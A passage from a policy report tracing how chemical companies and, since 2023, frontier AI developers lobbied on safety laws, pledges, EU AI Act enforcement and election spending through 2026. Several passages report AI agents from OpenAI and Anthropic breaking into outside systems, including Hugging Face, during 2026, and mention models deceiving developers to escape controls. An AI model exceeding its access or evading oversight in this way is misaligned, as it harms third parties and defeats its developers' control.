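A company may also try to reduce the demand for a law by promising to act without one. Whether this harms the public depends partly on whether the promise works. The best-studied example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which the American industry adopted in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main trade association required its members to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies that fell short.

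In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the government's register of toxic releases and adjusted for the size and type of each plant. Members tended to pollute more than similar companies to begin with. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties, because weak performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

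The study's main weakness is that membership was not random. Large, heavily criticised companies had more reason to join, and they might have done even worse outside the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this with data on more than 3,000 plants. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. In another study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

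Both findings can be right. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and damages the reputation of every chemical maker, so companies have strong reasons to help one another prevent explosions. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary programme may work fairly well where companies already want the result and need advice on how to achieve it, and badly where they would rather not pay for it.

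In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used survey experiments with members of the public, environmental activists and government officials to test whether voluntary programmes reduce support for binding law. Participants considered an environmental problem that the government might regulate, and the researchers randomly varied what they told them about companies' voluntary efforts. Because of this randomisation, earlier opinions are unlikely to explain differences in answers between participants who received different information.

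Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The result for activists is the most surprising, since one would expect them to be the most suspicious of corporate promises.

People may be right to support a law less if companies have already removed a third of the pollution, because the law then has less left to achieve and may not be worth its cost. But people respond when companies announce a pledge, and the benefit depends on what the companies do afterwards. A programme like Responsible Care could weaken support for pollution rules for years before anyone had the data to show that its members were lagging behind.

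The experiments probably overstate how long the effect lasts. Participants responded to a short description of the programme. They did not hear campaigners argue that it was too weak, or learn later that companies had broken their pledges. Responsible Care did not stop Congress from adding accident prevention duties for chemical plants to the Clean Air Act in 1990.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

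Companies that offer voluntary programmes are often responding to several campaigning groups at once, some much more confrontational than others. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg studied how the confrontational groups affect public opinion of the others. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Everyone read about the same moderate group, but the researchers varied whether the movement also included a radical one.

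Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The tactics made the moderate group look less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with it more.

The researchers measured only what people said about a group just after reading about it, not donations, votes or whether a company agreed to negotiate. More support for a moderate group also may not mean more support for the law it wants, because radical tactics could make people dislike the cause. Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose by about three percentage points, and people who had become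 more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive. But the survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events may have contributed.

### Comparison with the case histories

The statistics support the histories most clearly on the importance of public attention. American car makers gave way during televised hearings in 1966, but did much better over the next fifteen years, while officials worked on the details of passive restraints. This is consistent with Yackee's finding that groups have less influence when Congress is watching. Meng and Rode's finding that expected losers lobby more effectively also fits the many years that car makers and tobacco companies held off rules they disliked.

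Baumgartner and colleagues' results should make readers more cautious about histories of failed bills. Most proposals fail even without an industry advertising campaign against them, and historians seldom ask how likely a bill was to fail before the industry began to spend. The vote on the 1998 tobacco bill was so close that the tobacco companies' advertisements may well have been decisive, but the bill might also have failed without them.

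The experiments on voluntary programmes support Penna and Geels's account of why companies promise to act once hearings begin. But this tactic has limits. In 1966, car makers offered joint voluntary standards, the kind of industry-wide promise that worked best in the experiments, but Congress still passed the law.

The radical flank experiments fit the history of the 2016 chemicals law less well. The groups that opposed EDF's compromise seem to have strengthened EDF's bargaining position through tougher demands rather than radical tactics, but tougher demands made no difference in the experiments. The likely reason for the difference is that senators wanted the critics' endorsement, which the critics could refuse, and were not judging which group seemed more reasonable. The experiments did not test this kind of bargaining.

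The research on grants may also miss the slow absorption that Coy and Hedeen found in community mediation. Bertrand and colleagues detect influence by comparing years after a grant with other years. This comparison cannot detect even complete dependence if a non-profit takes money from the same company every year and never disagrees with it, because there are no years without a grant to compare.

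None of these studies tests whether companies eventually accept a law. The experiments last minutes, the research on comments follows a rule only until the agency finishes it, and Baumgartner and colleagues stopped after four years, far too soon to observe a reversal like the car makers' in 1981.

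## What AI developers asked of lawmakers and what they spent

Binding AI safety laws are too recent to show whether developers will accept them permanently. What the companies wanted is easier to establish, because since 2023 they have made many of their requests in letters, government filings and published plans.

### From the Senate hearing to California's veto

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that regulation was essential. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence, along with safety standards and independent audits. Congress was not considering such a bill, so the proposal placed little burden on OpenAI and did not commit it to any particular wording.

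European lawmakers did have a bill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has compiled the companies' positions up to late 2025. By its account, OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2023 to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google DeepMind argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the models they are built on, and Meta asked for exemptions for open-source systems. OpenAI sought these lighter duties in Europe in the same year that it suggested licences in Washington.

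The first serious American test was California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, submit to outside audits and report incidents. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. The institute reports that Google DeepMind also opposed the bill and that Meta lobbied against it, although the positions they formally registered, "oppose unless amended" for Google and "concerns" for Meta, seem to show companies bargaining over clauses.

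Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill and helped shape the final version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill in a post on X, even though it would have applied to his company xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so we don't know whether OpenAI, Google and Meta would eventually have accepted it.

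### Two state laws in 2025

The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that mostly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called its approach "trust but verify", but said it would prefer a federal law.

OpenAI took no public position on SB 53, but it wrote to Newsom about state regulation. It argued that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" and asked California to align with federal and global safety guidelines instead of adding its own requirements. At the time, there were no binding federal requirements. If California had agreed, OpenAI would still have had legal duties in Europe under European law, but California's law would have added very little.

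TechNet, a trade association, openly opposed SB 53. It said the bill was too broad and that the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or make security weaknesses worse. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among TechNet's members. Anthropic publicly broke with TechNet by endorsing the bill, but Google and OpenAI did not. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

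New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by state assemblyman Alex Bores, met similar opposition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta fought it through three groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). A group with ties to Google argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. The institute recorded no position from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December.

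### Attempts to override the states

While these bills were moving through state legislatures, several companies asked the federal government to preempt, or override, such laws. In 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and Obsolete compared the replies. OpenAI wanted preemption together with a national framework that was "purely voluntary". Meta wanted the federal government to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". Google asked for preemption and a unified national framework focused on national security. TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic's submission did not mention preemption.

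OpenAI's request counts as opposition because it would have replaced the state laws with nothing binding. Google's request is harder to classify because its framework might have contained binding duties.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. A later Senate version tied the ban to broadband grants. States that refused to comply would lose access to $500 million of new money, and states that took any of it would risk their share of a $42.5 billion fund if they regulated AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably displace. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the ban.

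Amodei argued against the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, it said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The Future of Life Institute suggests this was a move away from Amodei's position, but a company can prefer a federal law and still object to overriding state laws before Congress has written one.

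The administration and its allies tried again at the end of the year to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. That push failed too, according to Alan Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption. On 11 December, President Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some of the broadband money. The technology industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Butler replied that a president cannot abolish state laws.

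CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. CCIA also kept opposing individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

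xAI went to court over Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued too, and that Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The original Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Musk could therefore object to it and still favour rules against catastrophic risks, but the lawsuit is a clear sign of opposition to that particular law.

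### The FRONTIER Act

By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier safety bills, and OpenAI had changed its argument. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 3 June, called the states "valuable laboratories" and urged Congress to adopt their shared approach nationally, which it named "reverse federalism". The plan included independent assessments of frontier models, but an Institute for Security and Technology paper of the same title observes that the assessors could not stop a release. On 11 June Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

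On 4 June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have barred states, for three years, from regulating how companies build AI models. Two business associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Safety advocates attacked the limit on state regulation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

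Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption and put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that grow with a company's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model and disclose critical safety incidents. Companies with revenues above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Companies with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would have to retain an independent organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic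 risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

The Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The penalty would be up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that ignored a final order for its full 90 days could owe $900 million for a single violation.

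In return, states could impose no new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The July bill still limited state regulation, but it also imposed substantial federal duties. A company that supported it as written would have been accepting regulation that it could have avoided under the moratorium.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now backed the bill. In the office's *What They're Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The office quoted research institutes and advocacy groups, but no frontier developer.

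### OpenAI's change in September 2026

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules, eighteen months after the company had asked for a purely voluntary framework. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

OpenAI now wanted federal requirements for testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, though two years earlier it had objected to outside evaluations and incident reporting in SB 1047. It also wanted companies to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had breached. This proposal would have applied to OpenAI in July, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

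Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision. SB 813 would set up a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. OpenAI had lobbied against some of these bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane said only that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

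As Lehane describes the four bills OpenAI endorsed, only the chatbot bill would place many duties directly on a company like OpenAI. The other three mainly regulate assessors, auditors and DNA manufacturers.

He also described OpenAI's record generously. He wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but the Future of Life Institute found no public support from OpenAI for either in 2025. The institute's record ends before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and OpenAI praised both laws as models for Congress in its June plan. Support after a law passes makes repeal less likely, but it didn't help either bill pass.

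OpenAI attached conditions to its new position. It said the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, leave small developers alone and not become a way to restrict open models. It also said states should keep legislating until Congress acts. Lehane named no federal bill, but he said OpenAI expected to support one that "materially raises the safety bar" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

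Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive company in bipartisan talks at the Senate Commerce Committee. On 15 September, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company did not endorse the rest of the Act, including its emergency orders, penalties and preemption clause.

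OpenAI did not necessarily oppose the clauses it didn't endorse, and it already supported federal incident reporting in principle. The missing endorsement of emergency orders is more significant. Lehane wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and that OpenAI would stop its own work if it could not make a system safe, but he did not say that an official should be able to order a company to stop.

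### The rewrite after the midterm elections

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Then Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary that changed the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

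Two stricter proposals followed within days. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

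The MONITOR Act is close to Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, but its sponsors have the votes to bring it to the floor.

Meanwhile, company leaders were asking for more than they had in September. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported on two essays from 30 November. Amodei urged Congress to require risk assessments, put outside evaluators inside AI companies and give the government power to halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain. He also wanted a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company could use its latest model to train the next. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

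Amodei named three bills that he supported, and OpenAI backed them too. All three dealt with exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so they would bind suppliers such as Nvidia rather than Anthropic or OpenAI. A company commits itself to less by calling in general terms for a power to halt development than by supporting a bill that includes that power.

CCIA softened its language too. At a debate on 1 December, its president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies needed a consistent national approach. He did not reject mandatory audits, but said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. This was issue-specific lobbying, whereas seven months earlier CCIA had asked for a veto in Connecticut. Butler did not expect a federal AI law within a year, and a Republican state legislator from Utah had little confidence in one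 either (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The positions side by side

The table applies the signs from the start of the report to each company and law. "None recorded" covers both silence and views that a company kept private.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Federal override of state laws (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal safety law (2026) |
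|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Opposition | Opposition to state laws, with a voluntary framework in their place | Opposition in effect | None recorded | Issue-specific lobbying, with support for mandatory rules and audits |
| **Anthropic** | Issue-specific lobbying, then cautious support | Defence of state laws | Support | None recorded | Support, including a power to halt development |
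| **Google** | Opposition | Unclear, since its national framework might have been binding | Opposition through TechNet | Opposition through a trade group | None recorded |
| **Meta** | Opposition | Opposition to state laws | Opposition through TechNet, then mild approval | Opposition through trade groups | None recorded |
| **xAI** | Support from Musk | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

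OpenAI's entry on SB 53 is the least certain. A reader who gives more weight to the company's duties under European law could classify its letter as issue-specific lobbying. But OpenAI also belonged to TechNet, which was fighting the bill, and did not distance itself from that campaign.

The companies were rarely at the same step at the same time. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while Google's trade association was trying to defeat it. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted officials to have the power to block a release, while OpenAI wanted assessors without that power. OpenAI also went through the steps in an unusual order. It proposed licences, then opposed state bills, and then bargained over a federal bill.

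### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports on their lobbying spending. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which also lobbies on privacy, social media and many other issues, reported about $24 million in 2024. Executives have since put far more money into elections.

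Two networks of political groups did most of the AI industry's election spending in 2026. Leading the Future opposes rules that, in its words, "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). Public First, co-founded by Brad Carson, who attacked the June draft's preemption, supports stricter regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
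|---|---|---|
| **Large donors** | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm: $50 million together. Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million (Reuters) | Anthropic: at least $40 million (Reuters) |
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit) | More than $63 million (the group's own figure) |
| **Spent on the Bores primary** | $8 million against him (NDTV Profit) | $15 million for him (NDTV Profit) |
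| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

Reported totals vary partly because some count money committed and others count money spent. Leading the Future announced early on that it had $140 million committed, while NDTV Profit puts its spending at $54 million. Accounts of who funds Public First also differ. NDTV Profit names Amodei and other safety advocates as its funders and describes Anthropic as a partial backer, while Reuters reports that Anthropic itself gave the $40 million, to a group called Public First Action. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025 to influence state politics.

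Brockman's gift is about fourteen times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. OpenAI says the couple gave it in a personal capacity, which makes it weaker evidence of the company's position than a corporate donation. Still, by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had publicly called for mandatory rules, while a group its president had funded was trying to elect opponents of such rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation". Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

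The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The two networks together spent $23 million on it, and Bores lost although his side spent almost twice as much as the other. Leading the Future won, but its victory mobilised safety advocates, and the Brockmans dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

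Leading the Future's candidates won more often in November, but this is weak evidence of its influence. Many of them had hardly any record on AI and were running in safe seats that they would probably have won anyway. The results were mixed where its money might have mattered. The group spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in one of the year's biggest surprises. Byron Donalds, whom it helped in the race for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

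Public First picked closer and more relevant contests, and helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. It also backed Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Neither network spent nearly as much as Musk, who spent more than $445 million across the election, according to NDTV Profit.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump could veto an AI law. The group can therefore help stop a bill even if it loses most of its important races.

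### Why the companies moved in 2026

OpenAI explains its position by saying that its models improved quickly and the rules had to catch up. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies lend this some support. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the September statement to those incidents, and the proposal to notify victims of such break-ins is hard to explain without them. But in June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already asked Congress to adopt the states' approach. The incidents probably explain the urgency and some details of its September position more than its general direction.

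Public opinion had turned in favour of regulation earlier. In an Annenberg survey from the first half of 2026, cited by Hendrix, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In NBC's election day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A company that expected voters to elect a stricter Congress had good reason to support a moderate law first, as the imaginary boiler maker did once a strict law became likely enough. Philip Morris had made the same calculation in 2001. Lehane's request that Congress act before it adjourned fits this explanation well, but a company that sincerely feared its next model would also want Congress to hurry.

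Pressure from shareholders is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic listed its shares in mid-November, in the largest initial public offering ever, and OpenAI is preparing to follow. New shareholders may like predictable rules and dislike scandals, but Reuters points out that federal requirements could reduce profits by delaying new models, and Finnegan and Meckling found that companies exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more. Two weeks after its listing, Anthropic delayed work on a new model by at least six weeks and asked for the government to have the power to halt development, so investors had evidently not yet made it more cautious about regulation. Google and Meta, which have had public shareholders for many years, were among the strongest opponents of the state bills.

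Conviction explains Anthropic's record better than it explains OpenAI's. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, opposed the moratorium and put at least $40 million toward supporting candidates who favour regulation. It did so while Washington was hostile to such laws, when a company that was only hedging would be expected to stay quiet. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to appear safer than its competitors, so its conduct does not prove that it acted on principle alone.

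OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier proposal for licences. He made it before any bill existed, and his company then opposed SB 1047, which was weaker. A defender could say that the models of 2024 were not yet dangerous enough to justify SB 1047, and that OpenAI changed its view when the facts changed. That position is coherent, but a company could say the same if only the politics had changed. The revised FRONTIER Act should help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI argued for years that it wanted one national rule instead of many, and the new version would give it federal duties without removing the stricter state ones. If OpenAI mainly wanted uniform rules, it should now lose interest in the bill.

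## What AI developers did once rules or pledges applied

Developers begin adapting to a law only when it binds them, so their letters to legislators can't show whether they will accept it. By December 2026 frontier developers had legal safety duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Colorado had weakened a third law before it took effect. The companies had also made several legally unenforceable promises, which give some idea of how they behave without a penalty.

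### Who signed up to the European rules

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise providers for breaking them until a year later.

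A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Signing is weak evidence that a company is enthusiastic about the rules, because the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

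xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, the company said it supported AI safety, but it objected to other parts of the code and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Refusing to sign doesn't breach the Act, which still binds Meta but lets it comply by other means. Kaplan's argument would be stronger if Meta had published a full account of how it meets the Act without the code.

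### The campaign for delay

In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of more than forty other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Mistral then signed the code, so a signature alone doesn't establish a company's position on the Act. The company was preparing to comply while trying to postpone the duties, which is ordinary issue-specific lobbying.

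The companies got part of what they wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

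The case for the delay was reasonable. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and a firm can't easily design a product to meet unfinished standards. The amendments also added a ban, from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Critics could still argue that each postponement gives companies another chance to ask for repeal.

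The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposed delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over the companies that provide these models. Frontier developers therefore gained less from the Omnibus than employers, banks and manufacturers that use AI in high-risk systems.

### The first months of European enforcement

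Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor the companies. The Commission can also bar a company from the European market, which would cost a large developer far more than most fines.

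The office had already spent a year in private talks with developers. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models signed the code and are implementing it, and that its staff held technical discussions with them about managing risk. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue". In the first year, it is hard to tell whether this is sensible supervision or the start of the comfortable relationship that Bernstein warned about.

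The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative.

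According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a full summary of their training content and had not joined the informal talks. By then, the law had required the summary for a year, at least for new models. The Commission hasn't named these companies, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any of the largest developers.

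The harder test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during testing. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This looks like good-faith compliance, but the EU AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

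By late November the Commission had asked the companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies within weeks. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

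The Act may not cover the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches here. A company could argue that the exemption protects an experiment inside its own laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. If OpenAI or Anthropic relies on the exemption, it will be asking for a narrow reading of the Act, whose code it signed, at a time when both companies want Congress to pass stronger rules.

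Enforcement also depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A company that understates a model's risks can appear to comply for a long time.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

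Publishing a framework was a small change for the leading developers, which already had voluntary ones. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models reach certain capability levels.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, said that at that level OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law.

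According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to its safety report for the model, where it had clarified that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision.

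This may be what OpenAI had always meant. A model that can find security holes but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to go rogue, so the condition makes technical sense. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the document that accompanied the release, which raises the suspicion that it reinterpreted the rule to fit the release. It could have avoided this suspicion by amending the framework first and explaining why, as SB 53 allows.

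No public enforcement action over the release is known. The attorney general may have investigated and found nothing, may still be investigating, or may have had other priorities. The episode also exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law mostly holds developers to their own promises, so a company with a precise framework takes a greater legal risk than one with a vague framework. Detachable seat belts created a similar problem under the passive restraint rule.

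Outsiders know even less about incident reporting. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly, in most cases requiring death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside this definition, even though it was the best-known AI safety incident of the year.

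### Colorado's law

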